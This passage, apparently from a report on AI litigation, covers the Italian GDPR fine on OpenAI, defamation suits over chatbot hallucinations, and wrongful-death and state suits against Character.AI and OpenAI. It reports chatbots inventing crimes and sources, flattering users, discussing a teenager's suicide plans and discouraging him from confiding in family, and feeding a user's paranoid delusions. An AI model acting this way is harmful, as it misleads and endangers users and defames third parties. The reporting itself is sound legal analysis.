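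The fine came much later, in a decision dated November 2, 2024. The Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period (Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024)). That implies revenue of a little over €750,000.

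A judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI get a bank or insurer to guarantee the full amount. Clearview might have struggled to get such a guarantee. On March 18, 2026, the same court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. European rules generally put one national regulator in charge of a company that operates across borders, and Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), Italy should have handed the case over to Ireland once that happened. The loser normally pays legal costs in Italy, but the judge had each side pay its own because the question was new.

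OpenAI had set up the subsidiary in March 2023, so it was not simply a response to the proceedings the Garante began the following January. Still, recognition of the subsidiary wiped out a €15 million penalty without making ChatGPT any safer. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, which may mean nobody can. It warns that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer under investigation by about a dozen European regulators, could escape their fines by opening an office in one country before they decide. At the time of the ruling, the Garante could still appeal.

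European regulators have had more success with orders and negotiations than with fines. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an improved way to object. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently.

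## Defamation by chatbot: the suits by Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck and Wolf River Electric

Defamation law gives people a claim over false statements that damage their reputation, whereas privacy law mostly protects them from the exposure of true information. Chatbots make such false statements because a language model predicts likely text. When it lacks reliable information about someone, it may invent a crime or a lawsuit, an error known as a hallucination. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh counted the eighth and ninth American suits over defamatory AI output. By then plaintiffs had filed more than ten times as many AI copyright suits. Defamation claims rarely suit a class action because the law sets no fixed sum for each false statement and each victim must prove different facts.

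### Fault when nobody chose the words

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) lists four things a plaintiff has to prove: the defendant communicated a statement to at least one other person, it was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, the defendant was at fault, and the statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation. When a chatbot has made up a criminal record, companies rarely dispute that the statement is false and mostly argue about fault.

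A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The rule keeps powerful people from ruining their critics over honest mistakes. It still stands, though Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) reports that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch called for the Court to reconsider it when the Court turned down an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz.

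These rules assume somebody decided to publish the statement. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor, and the plaintiff's lawyer can ask them what they believed. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers find it implausible that a model "knew" whether its next word was true. The engineers know the model makes mistakes, but they don't know about a particular false statement when the model produces it. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a plaintiff suing a company must also connect the guilty state of mind to the particular people responsible for the publication (Adams, 2026).

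One way around the problem is to tell the company about the error. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a developer failed to correct false statements after notice. Courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint about a printed article comes too late to show what the editor knew when it was published. But a chatbot writes a new answer every time someone asks, so a complaint on Monday may show that the company knew about the falsehood when the chatbot repeated it on Tuesday.

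### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought the first American defamation suit against an AI developer. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried again it produced a summary in which Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that this was false, and ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

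Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on three grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*. One was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document and that its information stopped before the lawsuit began, OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, and he already knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

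Cason also found that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he had to prove as a public figure. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. He argued that releasing a product known to invent facts was itself negligent. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took.

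The last ground was that the output had not harmed Walters, which he conceded in his deposition. He could not collect punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

Even this very weak claim was expensive to defeat. The court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss on January 11, 2024, according to a brief Walters filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). OpenAI had used an ordinary motion, perhaps because an anti-SLAPP motion would have meant claiming ChatGPT's words as its own protected speech. It then had to go through discovery and pay an expert. The large law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) took over the case after that early loss, and another, Gibson Dunn (2025), credited seven of its lawyers with the win. If the defense took 2,000 hours at the largest practices' rate of $797 an hour, it cost about $1.6 million.

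OpenAI could probably have settled for much less. But as a repeat player it had reasons to refuse. Paying Walters would have encouraged other people with screenshots of embarrassing chatbot output to sue, and winning gave OpenAI a ruling to cite.

### Whether the ruling rewards accuracy or disclaimers

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the decision encourages developers both to warn users and to reduce errors. The finding on fault supports this, since OpenAI won partly by showing how much work it had done on hallucinations, and a developer that had done none would have had a weaker defense.

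Either ground would have been enough, which is a problem. If a disclaimer alone shows that no reasonable user would believe the chatbot, the developer wins without any evidence about accuracy. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers are sufficient, lawsuits of this kind are over.

Cason's ruling is somewhat narrower than that. She asked what a reader like Riehl would have believed, and he was an experienced user who had the real complaint. A landlord checking on a prospective tenant may have neither advantage. In that case, a court might find that the output stated facts and go on to examine how careful the developer had been.

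Even then, the test Cason used is lenient. It compares a developer's efforts with those of its industry, and Goldman notes that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard itself. A company could pass by working harder than its rivals even if its chatbot defamed thousands of people a day. Smaller developers might fail it for lack of money. The comparison also depended on which side had hired an expert. Walters never rebutted OpenAI's expert, so the judge heard only one account of good practice.

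Some warnings do make people safer. When ChatGPT said that it could not open Riehl's link, he had a specific reason to doubt the answer that followed, and he checked it. A standing notice that the chatbot may make mistakes doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. But OpenAI had not made ChatGPT stop after saying that it could not read the document, as a safer product would have.

OpenAI displayed its warnings before Walters sued, so his suit did not cause them. The company may have expected such suits, but it also had an ordinary commercial reason to tell customers not to rely on a product that makes errors.

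### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist known for social media campaigns against diversity programs at companies such as Walmart and Harley-Davidson. He sued Meta in the spring of 2025, after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. Quinn Emanuel reports that he had repeatedly told Meta about this claim and a second one, that he denied the Holocaust, and that Meta had failed to correct them.

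Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Neither side disclosed the terms, and no judge ruled on whether his notices to Meta proved actual malice.

Meta might have preferred this settlement to a trial because a consultant's fee is small compared with the cost of discovery. Discovery could have made public what Meta's employees wrote about Starbuck's complaints. His campaigns against other companies also gave Meta reasons to settle that had little to do with the strength of his claim.

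### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October. He had learned in December 2023 that the company's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini.

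Google's legal department received the written notices that Starbuck sent on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 outputs in his complaint all came later, between August 14 and October 17. Nine accused him of sexual misconduct, in two cases against a minor, and four placed him at the Capitol riot. Others gave him a criminal record, a fictitious ex-wife and a guilty plea for shooting a man in the leg. He says the chatbots also made up sources for these stories. Google does not contend that any of the 22 outputs is true.

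Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the outputs, shown actual malice or properly alleged damages. Adams rejected all three arguments on July 24, 2026.

Starbuck's main evidence that other people had received false statements about him came from the chatbot itself. He alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to treat the chatbot's statements as habitually false but accept this one as true. The objection is a good one, because a chatbot does not normally have access to records of what it told other users, and language models often invent details like an exact seven-digit figure. The same weakness affects Starbuck's allegation that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

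Adams let both allegations stand because a Delaware judge asks at this stage only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Federal courts apply a somewhat stricter test, requiring a claim to be plausible. Adams reasoned that the AI might be able to count its users and might have reported the number correctly, and she would not assume otherwise before discovery. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but treated it the same way.

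The complaint also made more conventional allegations that did not depend on the chatbot's confessions. Starbuck said that two people, whom he did not name, had approached him in 2025 after Google's AI gave them false information about him. Adams had not seen his notices because neither side had provided them, but she found it possible that they listed the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who then did nothing. For damages, she accepted Starbuck's account of fearing an attack on his family while the FBI was investigating death threats against him.

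The ruling left almost every difficult question for later. Only for purposes of the motion, Google had assumed that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that. She did not decide whether users saw a disclaimer, whether anyone besides Starbuck read the 22 outputs, or whether a letter to a legal department counts as notice to the engineers. She also did not have to choose between Delaware law and the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives.

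Starbuck will now need evidence, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that he will have to find the two people who approached him. Google may have records of who asked its chatbots about Starbuck and what the chatbots answered, and he has an obvious reason to request them. If he does, strangers' conversations would become evidence, as they did in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI.

### Why one company settled and the other fought

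Google has more reason than Meta to avoid a reputation for settling, because it faces at least three other American defamation suits over AI output. Suppose that defending one such suit costs $3 million and the plaintiff would settle for $1 million. Settling saves $2 million on that suit, but if it attracts ten more plaintiffs and Google pays each of them the same amount, the total is $11 million. Google would have done better to spend $3 million fighting the first suit if that discouraged the rest. There are very many potential plaintiffs, because almost anyone can question a chatbot about themselves until it produces something terrible.

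Google can also draw on earlier cases. Its lawyers in Delaware are from Wilson Sonsini, the firm that helped OpenAI defeat Walters, and they relied heavily on that ruling. Adams found the ruling of little use at this stage, because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence about what Riehl saw and knew.

Google has so far made its position worse by fighting, because plaintiffs with similar complaints can now cite a published decision that lets a claim through to discovery on thin allegations. Claims Journal describes Delaware as a popular place for politically charged defamation suits, and two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. The Hoover Institution's conversation with Volokh, *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), raised the prospect of a wave of costly suits. Even weak suits would have some nuisance value. Google can still win this case, and a final judgment in its favor would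 discourage many of those suits.

### Wolf River Electric and the value of cancelled contracts

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, noticed that customers were cancelling, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that the state attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. No such suit existed. The claim had appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes and places above the search results. The summary cited sources, but Wolf River says none of them supported the claim.

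Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) recounts that one customer had cancelled a $150,000 contract and did not reconsider even after the chief executive said the story was false. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and can point to lost money. Wolf River will probably need to prove only negligence.

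The size of the claim is harder to defend. Wolf River first told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024. Three months later it put its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Its documented cancellations total hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $150,000 per contract, the claimed damages equal about 730 to 1,400 lost contracts. Some customers surely read the summary and never called, but the company has to persuade a jury that this many did.

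Still, Wolf River's case would be worth bringing for far less than $110 million. A lawyer working for a one-third contingency fee would earn $1 million from a $3 million recovery. Many private people in the same position could not offer a lawyer that much. If a chatbot tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the applicant may never learn why the employer didn't call back.

Google tried to move Wolf River's case to federal court, where judges have a reputation for dismissing more suits and a local company has less of an advantage with the jury. Google had 30 days to do this after learning how much was at stake. It received Wolf River's letter on March 14, 2025, but didn't file until June 9, so a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026. In February 2026, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers described the case as still pre-trial.

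### A disclaimer in court

James Keene's suit in Illinois gives a better idea of how much legal protection disclaimers provide in search. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. In 2025, Google's AI Overviews described Keene himself as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim.

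Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take its AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). On September 14 Judge Thomas Durkin refused to consider this argument on a motion to dismiss, since the complaint mentioned no disclaimer and Keene's lawyers said their own test searches had not shown one. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes his explanation of why *Walters* did not help Google. He reasoned that Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that something was wrong, while a person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Durkin added that citing a source makes a summary look more reliable, even if a careful reader could open the link and find the error.

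He let Keene sue over three of the four statements, but not over the fourth, which called him a convicted drug trafficker. Because this happened in federal court, Delaware's lenient rules cannot entirely explain Google's loss in that state.

Adams had also refused to consider disclaimers that the complaint left out, and plaintiffs have good reason to leave them out. So a disclaimer may eventually help a company win, as it helped OpenAI, but it does not reliably spare the company the expense of discovery. That makes disclaimers less valuable as protection and leaves companies with more reason to prevent the errors.

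### Who is speaking

In the spring of 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI Overviews, which had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but ASIS International reports that Google did not correct the information. According to Techdirt, the court held that an AI Overview is Google's own content because it makes statements that appear in none of the linked pages. American judges have mostly avoided ruling on whether AI output is the developer's own content. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

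The publishers wanted the statements to stop, so their case did not depend on what anyone at Google knew or how many customers the publishers had lost. Germany also generally follows the English rule on legal costs, which makes a strong claim of modest value cheaper to bring. But the injunction protects only these two companies. Google could comply by suppressing a few sentences, and if its software confused another business with a fraudulent one, that business would also have to go to court.

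In the United States, the question of who is speaking arises under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for content "provided by another information content provider". Because of this law, people generally cannot sue Google over a defamatory page in its ordinary search results. An AI developer might argue that its chatbot likewise only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the falsehood did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, and nobody thinks this makes a newspaper immune.

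If somebody posts a lie on a website, Section 230 protects the website, but the victim can still sue the author. When a chatbot hallucinates a false claim, there is no other author to sue. Volokh, quoted by Reason, concludes that immunity for the chatbot's developer would leave the victim with no recourse against anyone.

The remix argument is stronger when the software distorts a real document. Sergii Grybniak brought the two suits that Volokh counted in June 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud in a case that he settled, and a court had found only that he sold unregistered securities. Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot on X, allegedly said that a court had found him liable for fraud. Most of that answer came from the SEC's accusations, but those accusations included no such finding.

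No American appeals court has settled whether Section 230 protects chatbot output, though trial courts have ruled on related questions. One judge found that a website keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts*, while other rulings suggest that it may lose the protection when AI rewrites advertisements. Courts have mostly decided chatbot cases without ruling on Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Section 230 was not among Cason's three grounds or Google's three arguments in Delaware.

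Section 230 affects legal costs as much as verdicts, because a company that can invoke it early avoids the expense of discovery. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes judges for steadily weakening it over several years, even for ordinary websites. AI developers therefore cannot count on it to make these suits cheap.

### What the companies changed

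The clearest legal change is in Germany, where a court order requires Google to stop specific false claims. This requirement would help the two publishers even if nobody could sue.

Complaints without a court order seem to have done less. Keene says Google apologized to him and blamed its AI for the errors. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his new complaint alleges that in June 2026, more than a year after he first wrote to Google, an AI Overview again described him as serving life without parole, and that others described him as a gun dealer and a "kingpin" as late as September. If that is right, Google either did not try very hard to fix the errors or could not make the correction last. Google cannot delete a sentence as a newspaper can on its website, because its model may produce the same falsehood in different words the next day.

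General disclaimers are close to exposure-only changes, for the reasons raised in *Walters*. Arbitration clauses are a clearer example. Microsoft's Bing combined information about an aerospace educator named Jeffery Battle and a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle, and in October 2024 the court sent the educator's suit to private arbitration. That made a public ruling less likely but did nothing to stop Bing from confusing people with similar names.

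A developer could also stop its chatbot from discussing a person who complains. This would reduce harm to that person but deprive everyone else of accurate information about them. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions a year about a mayor, and it answers 9,900 correctly and invents something damaging in the other 100. Blocking the mayor's name would prevent the 100 false answers but lose the 9,900 true ones, including any about a real scandal. It would also block answers about everyone else with the same name. Because the developer could owe damages for a false answer but not for a missing one, it has an incentive to block too much.

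Withdrawing a model from a public website would have similarly mixed effects. Fewer people would read its false statements, which would reduce harm, but the model would be no more accurate for those who still had access. The best remedy is a model that produces fewer fabrications or indicates when it lacks an answer. OpenAI convinced Cason that it had worked hard on this, but the company would have wanted a more accurate product anyway, so defamation suits explain at most a small part of that work.

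### Whether threats can steer political output

Meta's arrangement with Starbuck raises a different concern. A person has a right to have a company correct a false statement about him, but not to influence how its chatbot discusses politics with millions of other people. If reports of the deal are accurate, Starbuck gained some of that influence through a private contract, and activists with opposing views did not.

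Starbuck's lawsuits offer little evidence of deliberate bias. In the Google case, the main support for it is the chatbot's own output to that effect. Google's software made similar errors about a solar company, a former FBI informant and two Munich publishers, none of them an apparent political target. Ordinary hallucination explains those errors, and probably explains the ones about Starbuck too. Still, a chatbot that repeatedly and falsely accused conservatives of crimes would be a serious problem, and one of its targets might notice things that Meta's staff had missed.

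Companies have good reason to listen to complaints, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers advise AI developers to set up a procedure for handling them. But such a procedure could work best for people with lawyers and large audiences. A developer worried about being sued would review answers about famous and litigious people first, and might train its model to describe them more favorably than the facts justify. Private individuals, who have less chance to reply in public, would wait longer.

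Prominent plaintiffs can also help people who could never afford to sue. If Starbuck proves that Google showed actual malice by ignoring his notices, every later complaint to the company will carry more weight, whoever sends it. His settlement with Meta set no such precedent. Because the terms are secret, users of Meta's chatbot cannot tell whether Starbuck's advice made its answers more accurate or only more agreeable to him.

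## Deaths linked to chatbots: the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Families suing over chatbot-linked deaths mostly allege that the chatbot harmed its user, whereas defamation suits concern harm to someone the user asked about. The death cases are the best available test of whether lawsuits change safety practice, because the two main defendants, Character.AI and OpenAI, both changed how their products treat children soon after parents sued.

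### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The app Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters, each played by a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months in increasingly intimate conversations with its characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court that October. She alleged that the company had designed a defective product, failed to warn families about it and violated Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

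Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google. The founders had left Google to start the company, and in August 2024 Google hired them back and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to the startup's technology. Google could easily have paid a verdict that might have bankrupted the startup. Google denied having any part in designing or running the app. If that is true, making Google pay would have done little to make the app safer, though it might have led Google to examine its next deal more carefully.

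Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was a service, and service providers are usually liable only if they were negligent. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it took reasonable care. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway treated the app as a product for these claims because Garcia objected to specific design features.

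The company also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal early, so it faced discovery and possibly a trial before a higher court would consider the question.

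In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families with related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. They kept the terms private, so the public can't tell whether the company has to keep any particular safeguard. The settlement also means that no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in this case. Other families can still cite her order when a developer asks a judge to dismiss their claims before discovery.

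### Raine and the coordinated cases in San Francisco

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, and his parents found the conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. Their claims, listed in MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, include defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and violation of California's unfair competition law.

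Families like the Raines start with evidence that most people suing an AI company lack. The Raines could quote their son's conversations with ChatGPT in the complaint, so reporters and legislators could read them the same day. The New York Times, by contrast, litigated for nearly two years before a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a large sample of chats. The Raines still need discovery to learn what OpenAI's employees knew about the risk.

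Seven more suits followed that November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation was that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily (Fortune, 2025). In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. They alleged that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions about her, according to Fortune's report on that suit (2025).

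MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that on February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the California cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. The proceeding, JCCP 5431, brings suits from several counties before one San Francisco court for pretrial proceedings. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and must separately prove what caused the harm.

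Coordination makes these cases much cheaper to bring. Suppose a family has a 25 percent chance of winning $20 million and its lawyer takes a third. The expected fee is about $1.7 million, too little to pay for $5 million of discovery into how OpenAI built and tested GPT-4o. If 12 families split that discovery, each case's share is about $420,000. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits by December 1, which would reduce each share to about $150,000.

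The newest cases include one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who, at the start of December 2026, still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Other suits are proceeding outside the coordinated group. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause one over the Connecticut deaths, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI must therefore defend similar allegations in state and federal court at the same time.

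Survivors of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have brought the largest group of federal cases. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April for not telling the police about the alleged shooter, and that people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on September 2. If a company owes damages because it noticed dangerous users and did not report them, it has a reason to report such users, but it could also respond by looking less closely.

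### What OpenAI says caused the deaths

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, calling Adam's death devastating but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that he had thought about suicide for several years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had worked around its safeguards. It also relied on its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

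Proving causation is a serious obstacle for the families. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death, though they make exceptions. ChatGPT also had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. So the fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying proves almost nothing on its own, and the families have to rely on the content of the conversations. In Raine, the parents allege that the chatbot discouraged their son from confiding in his family and discussed his suicide plans with him.

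The 100 referrals support both sides. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it operated, but they also suggest that OpenAI's software could detect the danger repeatedly while the conversation continued. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT similarly warned the user and then carried on.

The terms-of-use defense seems weaker. Product liability law generally requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is highly foreseeable that a teenager will use a free website without asking a parent. If the defense succeeded, the clause in the terms would be an exposure-only change.

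OpenAI's position is stronger in the shooting cases, where a user chose to attack other people. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Tumbler Ridge may be harder to defend if discovery shows that employees knew enough to be alarmed.

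### How the states pay for their suits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a complaint that also names Altman. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Texas followed on October 23.

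The states rely mainly on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while knowing that it was not. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a post in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, notes that these statutes do not require an attorney general to prove that any specific consumer was harmed. That removes most of the causation problem, because a jury would have to decide only whether OpenAI misled the public, not why a particular teenager died.

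Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October suits share the same counsel and contain long identical passages. In April, Iowa's attorney general had asked for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee. In the request, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), the attorney general predicted "extensive, time-consuming discovery" of several companies and claims that no court had yet decided, but did not give the fee percentage. In similar cases against TikTok, the firm Edelson has typically worked for 20 percent, according to contracts obtained by Bloomberg Law (*States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*). Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told Bloomberg Law that outside firms let a small state like his bring cases it could not otherwise staff. Florida also has outside counsel, Keller Postman (2026).

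States save a great deal of money by sharing lawyers. Suppose that reviewing OpenAI's documents and preparing experts costs $16 million, and each state's own filings and hearings cost another $1 million. Eight states working separately would spend $136 million in total. With the same lawyers, they would spend $24 million, or $3 million each. Under a contingency fee, taxpayers owe the lawyers nothing if the states lose. OpenAI can also reuse its work across the eight cases, but it loses the advantage of being the only party with experience of all of them.

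Separate suits give the states more leverage. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said suing separately lets each state use its own law, and Hilgers said he wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). OpenAI has to persuade a different judge and jury in each state. Even if it had an 80 percent chance of winning each case, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 17 percent chance of winning all eight.

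Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that New Mexico won $942 million over Meta's claims that its platforms were safe for children, and that a separate settlement with other states could cost Meta up to $18 billion. A 20 percent fee on an award like New Mexico's would be about $188 million.

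A fee like that could lead the firm to favor a larger payment over stronger safeguards. At 20 percent, it would earn $100 million from a $500 million settlement with weak safeguards, but only $20 million from a $100 million settlement with strong ones. The attorneys general are supposed to control the litigation and can insist on the safeguards, but they depend on the firm's advice about what they can get.

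The deception theory is also limited because a company can stop deceiving people about safety by no longer calling its product safe. That is much cheaper than making the product safer, and it would leave children using the same chatbot.

The states have therefore asked for orders that go well beyond advertising. The eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas wants minors barred from ChatGPT and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. If a judge granted the request for an expert, Texas would have something close to a licensing system for OpenAI without its legislature having passed one.

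Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, defended going to court by noting that most of the more than 150 bills in Congress had not received even a committee vote. OpenAI responded that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI has a point, since an order against it does not protect a child who switches to another chatbot. But a company that has accepted costly rules also has a reason to want its rivals bound by them. Meta began urging competitors to adopt similar measures soon after its settlement.

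Attorneys general, most of whom are elected, also choose their targets. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans. In Texas, Ken Paxton sued OpenAI while running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The allegations may still be true, but a regulator that applied one rule to every chatbot would raise fewer suspicions about its motives.

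*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI by mid-October and argued that OpenAI's lawyers must now be considering bankruptcy. The private suits alone probably would not bankrupt the company. Paying $20 million in each of 80 cases would cost it $1.6 billion, while investors valued it at more than $850 billion, according to PPC Land. State penalties, which grow with the number of users, are the greater threat.

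### What changed and when

The table sets the main product changes beside the events that might have caused them.

| Date | Suits, laws, inquiries and press | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and newspapers report her son's death | Character.AI adds crisis-line messages, reminders of time spent and stricter limits on what minors see |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI, and Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
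| May 2025 | Conway lets Garcia's product claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | Press reports on Meta's chatbot rules for children; 44 attorneys general write to AI companies (25th); the Raines sue (26th) | OpenAI promises parental controls (26th); Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm |
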